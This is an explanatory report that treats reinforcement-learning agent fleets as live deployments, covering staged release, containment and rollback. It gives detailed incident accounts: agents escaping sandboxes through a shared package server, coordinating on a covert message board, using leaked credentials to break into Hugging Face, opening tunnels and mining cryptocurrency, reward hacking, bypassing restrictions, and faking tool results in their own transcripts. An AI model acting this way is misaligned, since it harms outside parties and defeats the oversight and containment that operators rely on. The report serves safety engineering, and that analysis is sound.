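# Running the agents in reinforcement learning as a live deployment: staged release, containment and rollback during training

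## What a rollout fleet is, and why its actions come before any update

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. AI companies now use it to train language-model agents, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots) connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files, install software or search the web. An agent needs a great many attempts at tasks to learn, so a company runs thousands of copies of the model side by side.

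A chatbot does harm only through a person who reads its answer and acts on it, as *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, but an agent with tools can take the harmful action itself. Training adds to the risk because the agent has to try actions it has not tried before. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that these may include deleting files and sending irreversible requests to outside services.

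Companies that run large websites have a related problem. Their systems can fail while people depend on them, yet their engineers change those systems every day. Site reliability engineering is the discipline of keeping such services working under constant change. Its practitioners release changes in stages, limit how far one failure can spread, and keep a way to return to the last version that worked. Some engineers already build agent training infrastructure as a separate service. *ProRL Agent* (2026) calls its design "rollout-as-a-service", though that design was chosen for convenience. Whether agent training should also adopt the web companies' safety practices depends on what happens in a training run, and in what order.

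### One training step

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to train coding agents. One of its tasks consists of a bug report, the code it concerns, and a set of tests. The training system starts a sandbox with the code already inside. A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands run. The policy, meaning the model in training considered as a rule for choosing the next action, then issues a command, reads the output, and issues another.

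When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its code changes, applies them in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The tests produce a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The whole attempt, from first action to last, is called a rollout. Web engineers use the same word for the gradual release of a new version. The record of what the agent saw, reasoned and did is called a trajectory.

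Trajectory and reward go to the learner, the part of the training system that turns scored trajectories into new weights, the numbers that make up the model. Amazon's learner uses a method called group relative policy optimization. As *ROSE* (2026) explains it, several rollouts start from the same state, and each finished trajectory receives a single score. The learner then compares each score with the average of its group:

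*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, and *A*ᵢ is the advantage of rollout *i*. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Suppose eight rollouts attempt the bug and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successes get an advantage of +0.75 each and the six failures get −0.25 each. The learner then shifts the weights to make the actions in the two successful trajectories more probable and the actions in the other six less probable.

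Each rollout gets a single score, so a command in the middle of a successful rollout receives the same credit whether it fixed the bug or broke something on another machine, unless the score includes a check for the breakage.

The new weights then go back to the machines that run the copies, and the next rollouts begin. The rollout fleet is all the copies acting at one time, together with the machines and services they use. The system occasionally saves the weights, and each saved version is called a checkpoint.

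### Training that does not wait for the slowest rollout

In synchronous training, the weights stay frozen while a whole batch of rollouts runs, and the learner starts only after the last one finishes. This leaves machines idle, because a few rollouts run far longer than the rest. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, measured how long sandboxes last at DeepSeek. The median was 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 for small virtual machines, but the longest-lived one per cent lasted more than three hours.

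Asynchronous training removes the wait. At Amazon, the learner updates the model from the groups that have finished while the other rollouts continue. DeepSeek alternates between rollouts and learning on the same chips, so it pauses the rollouts, updates the weights, and then resumes each rollout where it stopped. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on one of the company's models, describes using this method for nearly all its reinforcement learning. A rollout can therefore begin under one version of the policy and take a harmful action under another.

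It also takes longer for an action to have any influence on training. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split the delay into two parts. Number the versions of the weights in order. If the policy chose an action under version *v*, the rollout ended when the learner had reached version *c*, and the learner used the trajectory at version *j*, then

*j* − *v* = (*c* − *v*) + (*j* − *c*).

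The first part builds up while the rollout is still running, and the second while the finished trajectory waits in a queue. (The paper averages this over every token, or word fragment, of the trajectory.) If an agent acts under version 100, in a long rollout that ends at version 103, and the trajectory waits until version 105, the model has been updated five times without using that action, and version 106 is the first that can reflect what happened.

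Some trajectories never reach the learner. Old data can destabilize training, so *Motif 3* (2026) discards any trajectory more than one update old, and the method Li and colleagues propose also drops surplus trajectories when the queue grows too long. This is sensible for learning but somewhat worrying for safety, because an agent may do something harmful and the system may then drop the trajectory that would have carried the penalty.

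### The order of events

Write *p*ₜ for the probability that a rollout under version *t* of the weights does something harmful outside its sandbox, and *N*ₜ for the number of rollouts under that version. The expected number of harmful rollouts over the run is

*N*₀*p*₀ + *N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + …

A penalty for something the agent did under version 0 can lower *p*₁ and later terms, or in the asynchronous case perhaps only *p*₆ and later terms. It cannot lower *N*₀*p*₀, because those rollouts have already happened, so no penalty, however severe, prevents the first harmful act. This hardly matters for most mistakes. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem, for example, does no harm, and training depends on learning from such answers. It does matter when even one occurrence is unacceptable, as when the agent posts a password on a public page or breaks into a stranger's server.

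In a mundane case from DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues describe an agent that searched for text across an entire file system, read an obscure system file, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers on one machine can share a kernel, so a crash may also stop other tasks. DeepSeek scores such a crash as a failed trajectory and sends a "repercussion" signal to the training framework. This may well make the next crash less likely, but it happens only after the kernel has crashed.

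The outlook is worse if the harmful act earns reward. The advantage formula does not distinguish an honest pass from a dishonest one, so if one of the two successful rollouts in the group of eight succeeded by breaking into something, the learner makes breaking in more likely. Earning reward by a route the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking. OpenAI found instances in training when it investigated how its agents came to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, used this to access the program, and copied it into its answer. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which its interface did not allow, so it gave itself administrator rights and changed the time by bypassing the interface.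 Both agents received a positive reward.

OpenAI also found that such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one training run behind the model chiefly responsible. We can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of growing skill using a single run selected after an incident. But reinforcement of this kind needs no special explanation, because the learner reinforces whatever earns a high score.

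This argument applies only to a penalty for the act itself. It doesn't rule out lowering *p*₀ beforehand by training the model on similar situations with fake tools, which seems to help. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, a second model simulated the results of every tool call, and 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. A penalty also works only on harm that the scoring system detects. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), on models that judge safety during training, distinguishes two patterns to watch for. In "concentration", training removes the harm the judge detects faster than the harm it misses, so total harm may fall while a growing share of it goes unpenalized. In "escape", the policy moves more of its harm into the judge's blind spot.

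### When nothing outside is within reach

The argument loses its force if a rollout can reach nothing beyond its own sandbox, because the worst an agent can do then is wreck a disposable machine. For web agents whose actions have real effects, *What Broke & Why* (2026) sets a flat rule of training on a copy of the site, never the live one. DeepSeek builds imitation versions of business software for some of its tasks. A sealed environment doesn't have to produce a weaker agent. *SearchGym* (2026) reports that an agent trained entirely on synthetic search beat a web-enhanced rival by an average relative margin of 10.6% across nine benchmarks.

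Still, plenty of training reaches outside the experiment. *SearchGym* estimates that training on live search would take about 720,000 calls to commercial search services for one pass through the training questions (30,000 questions, eight rollouts each, three searches per rollout). *Iris* (2026) trained its agent on live search nonetheless. Cursor goes further in *Real-time RL for Composer*, training its coding assistant on the work it does for real users, with a new checkpoint every five hours. Cursor uses real users because it considers a person much harder to simulate than a computer. That fleet is a live deployment in the full sense, since its actions can affect people, data or systems outside the experiment.

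Most coding agents fall in between. Their tasks need software packages, and blocking every connection can cause scoring errors. When Yan and colleagues checked 500 known-good fixes in a sandbox that could send nothing out, 11 got a different verdict. Operators therefore tend to allow some egress (network traffic that leaves a sandbox or cluster), often to an internal server that fetches packages from the internet. Such a server may offer a transitive path, which is a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service, and OpenAI's agents found one.

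A sandbox that looks isolated may not be. In a live check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labeled as cut off from the internet reached it, because only a patched version of the software installed the block. An operator who says the argument doesn't apply because the sandboxes are isolated has to test that isolation.

### How many chances a fleet has

Huang and colleagues report that one unit of DeepSeek's platform has nearly 160 machines, handles about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and runs some 380,000 at once at peak. A single job may request 32,000. DeepSeek has several such units, and demand reached millions of simultaneous sandboxes while it trained V4.1. Amazon's system is much smaller, with 3.1 million sandboxes over two weeks and 122 training runs, and a peak of 11,858 at once.

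A sandbox is not quite a rollout. DeepSeek's totals include evaluation, where the trajectories measure the model and do not train it, and Amazon uses a separate sandbox for grading. Evaluation rollouts can do the same damage as training rollouts, though, so it makes sense to leave them in when counting chances of harm. Treat each of DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes as one rollout, then, and suppose that one rollout in a million does something harmful outside:

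3,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 3 harmful rollouts a day.

If every rollout used two sandboxes the answer would be one and a half, which is not much more comforting.

A different calculation applies to a single batch. Take 8,192 rollouts, the size of a burst that DeepSeek used to test its platform, and a harmful rate of one in 10,000. Each rollout is harmless with probability 0.9999, so all of them are harmless with probability 0.9999 multiplied by itself 8,192 times, which is about 0.44. The chance of at least one harmful rollout before the next update is

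1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8,192 ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

If the correction arrives one batch late, as it easily can in asynchronous training, 16,384 rollouts run before it and the chance is 81%. For a job of 32,000 rollouts, the chance is 96%.

Both rates are illustrative, and the second calculation also assumes that rollouts go wrong independently, which is probably false. Every copy runs on the same or nearly the same weights, and the rollouts in a group face the same task, so a broken task that leads one copy to do something harmful is likely to lead others in its group to do the same. In the extreme case, all eight rollouts in a group do the harmful thing or none does. The expected number per batch stays at about 0.8, but the chance of any harm falls to roughly 10%, and any harm that does occur happens in all eight rollouts of a group. Real fleets presumably lie between independence and this extreme,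 with fewer bad batches than the simple formula predicts but more harmful rollouts in each.

### Harm during learning as an older research problem

Research on harm during learning, known as safe exploration, began long before fleets of language-model agents existed. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer seeks the highest expected reward subject to a limit on expected harm, and many methods guarantee only that the policy will respect the limit by the end of training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy run during learning to respect the limit, including the slightly altered ones the algorithm tries in order to choose its next update. The method pushes the policy back harder as it nears the limit and keeps each step too small to cross it. In the paper's experiments, the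 method stayed within the limit throughout, while a standard method repeatedly exceeded it but came closer to the best possible reward. The guarantee holds with high probability and depends on a starting policy known to be safe by some margin, a finite set of situations, and human judgments from which to estimate the remaining margin. An agent fleet has little of this. Its situations include live servers and whatever other agents have left on them, harm outside the sandbox may not affect the score, and nobody knows the starting model's margin. Perhaps the most serious mismatch is that the limit applies to an average over trajectories, so a policy can satisfy it and still do something irreversible once in a million attempts.

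### Canary, blast radius, rollback

Engineers of online services assume that some bad changes will get through despite testing. One safeguard is the canary, a small, time-limited release of a change that is compared with an unchanged control before the change goes further. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version of a web service that fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to 5% of traffic instead of all traffic cuts the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%, and the engineers learn the same thing. In a rollout fleet, the change could be a new checkpoint, with a few hundred rollouts using the new weights while the rest stay on the old ones. That many rollouts would reveal a fault that hits one request in five almost at once, but would usually miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000.

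Blast radius is the set of systems and people that one failure can affect. Engineers shrink it by dividing a service into self-contained cells, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. DeepSeek's units serve partly this purpose, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the split as a way to keep one memory-intensive task from starving unrelated experiments of resources. But the units share a single file system for the images from which sandboxes start, so they are not fully isolated from each other. Isolation inside the cluster also does not protect other people's servers on the internet.

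Rollback means returning a system to an earlier known state. In Google's example, a team that can't roll back has to find and fix the defect while users continue to suffer from it. For a model, the obvious way to roll back is to load an earlier checkpoint. This removes whatever the policy has learned since, but it does not recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Such effects call for a compensating action, a new action that offsets an effect nobody can undo, such as replacing the password. The number of these effects an operator faces depends heavily on the detection delay, the time between a harmful action and when someone who can stop the run learns of it. On a typical day, one DeepSeek unit starts about 2,000 more sandboxes during each minute of that delay.

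## What agents have done outside their sandboxes during training

OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have each published a first-hand account of agents that reached systems outside their sandboxes or damaged the machines that hosted them. OpenAI was explaining a break-in at another company, Alibaba was presenting a new model, and DeepSeek was describing its sandbox platform. Because none of them set out to write about the safety of training, the accounts vary in detail, from OpenAI's, which gives times to the minute, to DeepSeek's, which gives no dates.

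The most serious event, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets), happened during evaluation, not training. Evaluation trajectories never reach the learner, so the break-in is not direct evidence of what agents do while their weights are changing. It is still relevant because OpenAI ran training and evaluation on the same sandbox platform and the model had learned its habits in training. The direct evidence of a hazard in training comes from smaller events in the two months before the break-in.

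### Notes in a package server

OpenAI's sandboxes got their software packages from an internal server running a product called Artifactory. Many rollouts shared one set of login details for the server, which also let agents write files to it. Those files remained on the server after the sandbox was discarded, so later agents could access them.

OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence. The right-hand column matters most for judging what the events prove.

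| Date (2026) | What agents did | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first file to the package server | Not stated |
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet through the server, and failed | Training |
| 12 May | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Training |
| 13 May | Used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for the same file | Training |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Training, according to OpenAI's later summary |
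| 26 May | Wrote to Hugging Face with other people's credentials | A "research workload", not specified further |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the server, which then broke down | Evaluation |
| 8 to 13 July | Started a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Evaluation |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Evaluation |

On 8 May, the agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access, so the task was effectively impossible, though OpenAI had not meant it to be. After a long search for another way, the agent tried to get the package server to fetch outside material. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file on the server.

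Four days later an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and wrote a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" (OpenAI writes in its dated table that the file was missing from an "evaluation", but places the note in a training run in the main text and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).) The next day an agent from the same training experiment needed the same file. This run did have internet access, through a gateway that OpenAI controlled. When public searches turned up nothing, the agent tried Hugging Face, using an access token that a user of the site had exposed by mistake.

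The harm up to this point was slight. Somebody's credential had been used for a purpose its owner never agreed to, and a server held some stray files. The more important change was that rollouts were no longer separate from each other. From 13 May, other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. Agents with quite different tasks could now use a trick that one agent had discovered, including agents that started days later under newer weights.

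On 26 May agents used information from the board, among other things, to get the package server to pass their requests to the outside world, which the agent of 8 May had failed to do. Less than two hours later other agents, which had internet access through the controlled gateway, began writing to Hugging Face. They had found six access tokens that users had exposed publicly. At 20:04 UTC they wrote a file to a repository tied to one user's account. At 20:49 they set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's own hosting service, and by 20:54 they were sending a Google search through it. At 21:08 they used this relay to set up a second one under a different account.

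The relay first worked 49 minutes after the first write, so an operator who took an hour to detect the writes would have been too late to prevent it. A team inside OpenAI did notice some of the board activity and the disallowed internet access around this time. OpenAI describes no damage from the writes and has found no evidence that they were connected to the July break-in. It attributes them to "an unrelated research workload" without specifying whether that was training or evaluation, so they shouldn't be counted as training incidents, though they are good evidence of what agents on this platform could do.

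### The break-in at Hugging Face

The remaining events come from runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a software flaw, which it has to exploit and then bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for these runs to measure the most the models could do.

On 26 June agents in one of these runs gave themselves administrator control of the package server. They used it to run commands there until late on 4 July, when the volume of their activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board.

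OpenAI then let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

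Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. Participation in the attack grew even faster after an agent found, early on 11 July, that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and that over 90% of them joined in. Several hundred rollouts failed together on many different tasks, whereas the earlier calculation for a single batch treated eight failing together on one task as the extreme case.

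By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production servers that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for databases, cloud storage and the company's internal messaging. Some of the private data they copied ended up in public repositories, partly encrypted. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. They stored stolen material in someone's account at a company that OpenAI does not name.

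On 19 July agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, though no customer data was affected. That same day, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package server, and used it to become administrators again without repeating the original attack. Material left behind by one bad rollout can make the next one easier, even when a different model is acting.

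Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report instead describes them as looking for solutions online. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the paper behind ExploitGym and assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. OpenAI concedes that the attack did not improve their scores.

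This matters for training because a common response to reward hacking is to find and close loopholes in the scorer. The agents here did great damage while looking for a loophole in a check that did not exist. A better scorer might not have stopped them, because they were acting on what they had read about the scoring.

Some agents refused. One reasoned that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical" and did not take part, and others argued against particular tactics. Another agent stopped because it recognized that Hugging Face was not its target, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO". Nearly all of these agents shared the same weights, so a refusal in one rollout did not reliably predict what the next would do.

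The outside investigation has limits as evidence. Its agreed scope excluded the incidents in training. The investigators had six days on site to review over a thousand very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They report that it made errors they did not catch for some time.

Some of the transcripts were also unreliable. In at least 96 of about 1,300, agents had faked the result of a tool call, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, but the discrepancy matters because the learner trains on the trajectory and investigators read it afterwards. Operators would benefit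 from keeping a second record somewhere the agent cannot write.

### Whether training taught the behaviour

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the training runs that had produced the research model and found the rewarded cheating and the rising rate of out-of-bounds probing described earlier. The probing was particularly common when a tool or connection the agent expected was missing or not working.

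The review also found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level during one training run, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that the increase began with legitimate tasks in which it gave agents a tool for working together, and they learned that collaboration was rewarded. Some then collaborated without the tool by leaving notes in shared systems, and training reinforced that too.

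The programmer Simon Willison dates the start of training for the "highly persistent" model to 11 June, in a timeline taken from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The first message board was a month old by then. OpenAI confirms that the model trained while both the board and the unintended internet access were available.

This evidence makes a reasonable case that training contributed to the behaviour, though OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". How much it contributed is unknown. OpenAI adjusted its monitors with hindsight to find the kinds of behaviour seen in July, and it has published no comparison run in which that behaviour earned no reward. It could start such a run from the same checkpoint, give zero reward to every rollout that tampered with infrastructure, and see whether probing rose anyway.

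The same weights also seem to behave very differently in different settings. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Research workloads, including training, often lack that software and those instructions. So some of what looks like a lesson from training may be how a capable model behaves when nobody has told it to stay within bounds.

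Impossible tasks are the other suspect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. If *D* is the number of tasks discussed, the unsolved tasks came up at a rate of 0.93*D*/198 and the other 700 at a rate of 0.07*D*/700. Dividing the first by the second gives

(0.93 × 700) / (0.07 × 198) ≈ 47.

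An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved.

"Never solved" is not the same as "impossible", however. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the named flaw. That is higher than the 22% never solved, perhaps because a model can sometimes get the right flag by another route. Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board. The ratio of 47 therefore combines the effects of a hopeless task and extra time. But the training incidents of 8 and 12 May also suggest that hopeless tasks have an effect, since in both cases the agent lacked a file it needed to do the job.

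In training, unlike in evaluation, impossible tasks can also reinforce cheating. The group-relative method described earlier shows how, though OpenAI does not disclose whether it uses that method. If eight rollouts attempt a task with no honest solution and all eight are honest, they all score 0, so the average and every advantage are 0 and the model learns nothing. If one of them cheats and passes, the average becomes 0.125, the cheating rollout gets an advantage of +0.875, and the seven honest ones get −0.125 each. On a solvable task, training could also reinforce honest successes, but here the cheat is the only success. OpenAI tries to repair broken training tasks, but admits that at its scale it is difficult to make sure every task can be solved as intended.

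### Tunnels and mining at Alibaba

A case from Alibaba is probably the most quoted example of an agent escaping during training, but it is also the least certain. *Let It Flow* (2025), the company's paper introducing an open-source agent called ROME, describes the case.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first took this for an ordinary security problem, either a misconfigured network rule or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular rollouts in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs of those rollouts, the agent was making the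 tool calls that led to the traffic.

In the most striking instance, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an address outside the company. Because such a tunnel starts from the inside, it can let an outsider past a firewall that blocks incoming connections. The team also found that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. No task prompt included a request for tunnels or mining, and the tasks required neither. The harms the team reports are lost computing power, higher costs, and exposure to legal and reputational trouble.

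The obvious alternative explanation is a malicious software package. Coding agents constantly install packages, which can run hidden code during installation. The logs would then show the agent making a tool call that led to mining, as the team reports, even though the agent had only installed something it needed. This arguably explains the tunnel better too, because a tunnel into Alibaba's cloud is much more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent that can already run commands there. An attacker could also have hidden instructions in a file or web page that the agent read, in which case the agent would have issued the commands itself, but on the attacker's instructions.

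Some evidence counts against a bad package as the cause. The team first suspected an intruder but dropped the idea after reading the logs, and people who read the commands would presumably notice if an agent had merely installed a package. But the recurrence across runs proves little, because a bad package in a shared image or mirror would also recur.

Matching timestamps cannot show that a rollout caused an alert. If a thousand rollouts are always running, every alert will coincide with at least one of them. The match is more informative if each sandbox has its own network address, because the alert can then be traced to a single sandbox. Even then, identifying the rollout does not show who wrote the code that ran in it.

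The best evidence that could settle the matter would be the commands, with a record of which process started which. If the agent typed the tunnel command, including the outside address, and nothing it had read contained that address, the package theory would be much less likely. If an installation script started the tunnel, the agent was probably not responsible. It would also help to know who owned the outside address and which account received the mining proceeds. Alibaba could also rerun the same tasks from the same checkpoint in a sealed environment, once with the original packages and once with clean copies. If the agent still tried to mine with clean packages, the policy would be responsible. The team's account includes no commands, addresses or count of the rollouts affected, so for now either explanation is possible.

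It is also unclear which model was acting. The team writes that the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, which would mean the model was ROME. But the paper describes the incident in its part on preparing data, where other models produced example trajectories for ROME to learn from, and the team used its findings to build safety data for later training. If one of those other models was responsible, the incident is not evidence of what reinforcement learning does to an agent.

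These doubts matter less for containment, because a boundary that would have stopped a malicious package would also have stopped a misbehaving agent. Code running in a rollout reached an outside machine, even though the same paper describes the platform as enforcing network policies for each sandbox. The first warning came from the firewall, not from the team's training metrics.

### Reward hacking and accident at DeepSeek

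Huang and colleagues describe a range of more ordinary problems at DeepSeek. They do not separate training from evaluation or report how often each problem occurred, so their account is best read as a list of what can go wrong. It is useful because it covers both agents that sought answers through unintended channels and agents that broke things.

Inside the sandbox, agents searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers, sent forged requests to the service that runs their commands, and tried to replace a basic system program to get around checks. Outside it, they scanned for other servers they could reach and downloaded published code that already did what the task asked them to write. In response, DeepSeek restricted access to the files and internal channels involved. One agent then tried to get around the new restrictions with a low-level disk operation, which corrupted the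 filesystem's records and forced the filesystem to shut down.

The accidents were more ordinary. One was the text search that crashed a kernel, mentioned earlier. In another, an agent was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine as an exercise, but it ran the attack commands in its own container by mistake and crashed the kernel it was running on. Another agent ran a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform saved the output, which grew to tens of gigabytes.

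An unintended action is reward hacking if it is a way of getting the reward, and an accident if it does damage that contributes nothing to the score and often ruins it. You can't tell the two apart by how severe the damage is or how hostile it looks. The misdirected attack looks alarming in a log but was a mistake, while downloading someone else's finished code breaks nothing but is reward hacking.

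Some events combine a slip with an attempt to raise the score. The agent at DeepSeek was looking for answers when it shut down the filesystem, but the shutdown was no use to it. Similarly, the agents that brought down OpenAI's package server on 4 July by overloading it depended on that server. The mining at Alibaba was hardly a slip, and nobody has suggested how it could have raised the agent's score, which is one more reason to take seriously the possibility that a malicious package was responsible.

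The distinction between hacks and accidents matters to an operator because training makes successful hacks more common but makes accidents that crash the task less common, at least where the operator scores crashes as failures. An agent that runs an endless command and fills a disk with useless output may still pass its tests, though, and training will then reinforce that command along with everything else in the trajectory.

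Reward hacking and accidents also call for different remedies. An operator can counter reward hacking by repairing the task, improving the scoring, or putting the answers out of reach, though blocking one route can push an agent towards a more destructive one, as the filesystem case shows. Capping storage and not sharing a kernel between tasks help more against accidents, and these measures work whatever the agent was trying to do. Huang and colleagues say that their file and network restrictions mainly address answer-seeking and are not a general defence against failures such as a kernel crash. An operator who saw only the failure reports could easily have grouped the filesystem shutdown with the kernel crashes as another infrastructure fault, and let the search for answers continue.

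## Listing what the fleet can reach and limiting how far a failure spreads

To limit how far a failure spreads, an operator must know where it could go. The easiest places to list are the addresses a sandbox may connect to directly. DeepSeek's training framework sets these separately for each task. Huang and colleagues give the example of a sandbox that may reach PyPI, the public library of Python packages, but not NPM, the equivalent for JavaScript.

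Listing the systems a sandbox can contact directly is only a start, because a permitted service may pass requests on. DeepSeek's agents, for example, obtained code from GitHub through proxies that supply packages for the Go programming language. One way to find such indirect paths is to draw an arrow from system A to system B whenever code running in A can make B do something, such as store a file or fetch a page. The sandbox can reach every system that a chain of arrows from it leads to. Deleting its direct arrow to the internet therefore achieves little if other arrows still lead there through a package server.

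Many arrows exist only for someone with the right credential, so the inventory also has to cover every password and access token that a rollout could obtain. Some are easy to forget, such as the machine's own login details, which a program on a cloud machine can often get from an internal address called the metadata service. Yan and colleagues block that address at Amazon, and their sandboxes carry no login for the software that manages the cluster. Credentials from outside are harder to deal with because nobody can list all the passwords that strangers have leaked, so an inventory that includes the open internet can't be complete. In July, OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a single public dataset, on top of the six they had found in May.

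The list should also include other rollouts, which an operator who thinks only about outgoing traffic will miss. In a live check at Amazon, an unrelated program on the cluster ran commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked. If one of those had been a grading sandbox, the program could have changed its files and therefore the reward. Rollouts can also affect each other through leftover material. OpenAI's agents once replaced a trusted sandbox image in the package server's cache with one of their own, although OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran it.

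### Whom an action touches, and whether anyone can reverse it

For each system on the list, the operator needs to know whom an agent's actions there would affect and whether anyone could reverse them. The table sorts some typical actions by these two criteria and gives a suggested default setting for training.

| Action | Who is affected | Reversible? | Default in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files or run tests in the sandbox | Nobody else | Yes, by discarding the sandbox | The real thing |
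| Install a package | Other rollouts, if they share the server | Usually | A read-only mirror |
| Search the web or read a page | The site's owner, slightly | No, but it seldom matters | A snapshot or recording |
| Write to a shared internal service | Current and later rollouts | Only if the operator finds every copy | A private replica |
| Change a record in an online account | The account's owner | Sometimes | A replica |
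| Pay, publish, delete or send a message | Outsiders | No | A replica, with a dry run before release |

The operator has to classify each service by what it accepts, whatever its purpose, because a service meant for reading may also accept writes. In May, OpenAI's agents wrote to Hugging Face through the gateway that was supposed to give them controlled access to web content. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, agents wrote messages to each other in folder names, which required only the ability to create a folder.

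### Replicas, recordings and dry runs

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) takes the strictest position on live systems. During training, agents whose actions have side effects may use mock services, a dry-run mode or a copy of the site, but never the live system, because an exploring agent that can reach a real delete button may well press it thousands of times overnight. Agents may use the live system only after release, with limits on their scope and rate, and with a person confirming risky actions.

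This rule comes from engineering judgment rather than experiments. It hardly needs experimental support for payments and deletions, but it is more debatable for agents that mostly look things up. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a web agent directly on live websites because they consider recorded demonstrations too narrow for a web that keeps changing. After training on only 2,200 tasks, their agent completed 67.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on live sites. Of the eight systems in their comparison that learned by interacting with an environment, only three, including theirs, used the open web. When choosing training tasks, the team removed unstable sites, near-duplicates and overlaps with the tests, but none of these filters prevents an agent from taking an action with serious consequences.

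In Apple's *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) instead did their reinforcement learning on recorded and synthetic websites. Their agent scored 39.2% on the same test, almost 28 points lower. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from using these safer sites instead of the live web, because the two projects used different starting models and demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues also let their agent take several browser actions in one step.

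Apple's results before and after training are more useful. Training raised its model's score from 28.6% to 39.2% on the live test, a gain of 10.6 points, and from 56.9% to 70.6% on synthetic sites new to the agent, a gain of 13.7 points. Most of the improvement seems to have carried over to the real web, though some of it presumably came from the demonstrations the agent studied first. A proper comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one on live sites and the other on copies of those sites.

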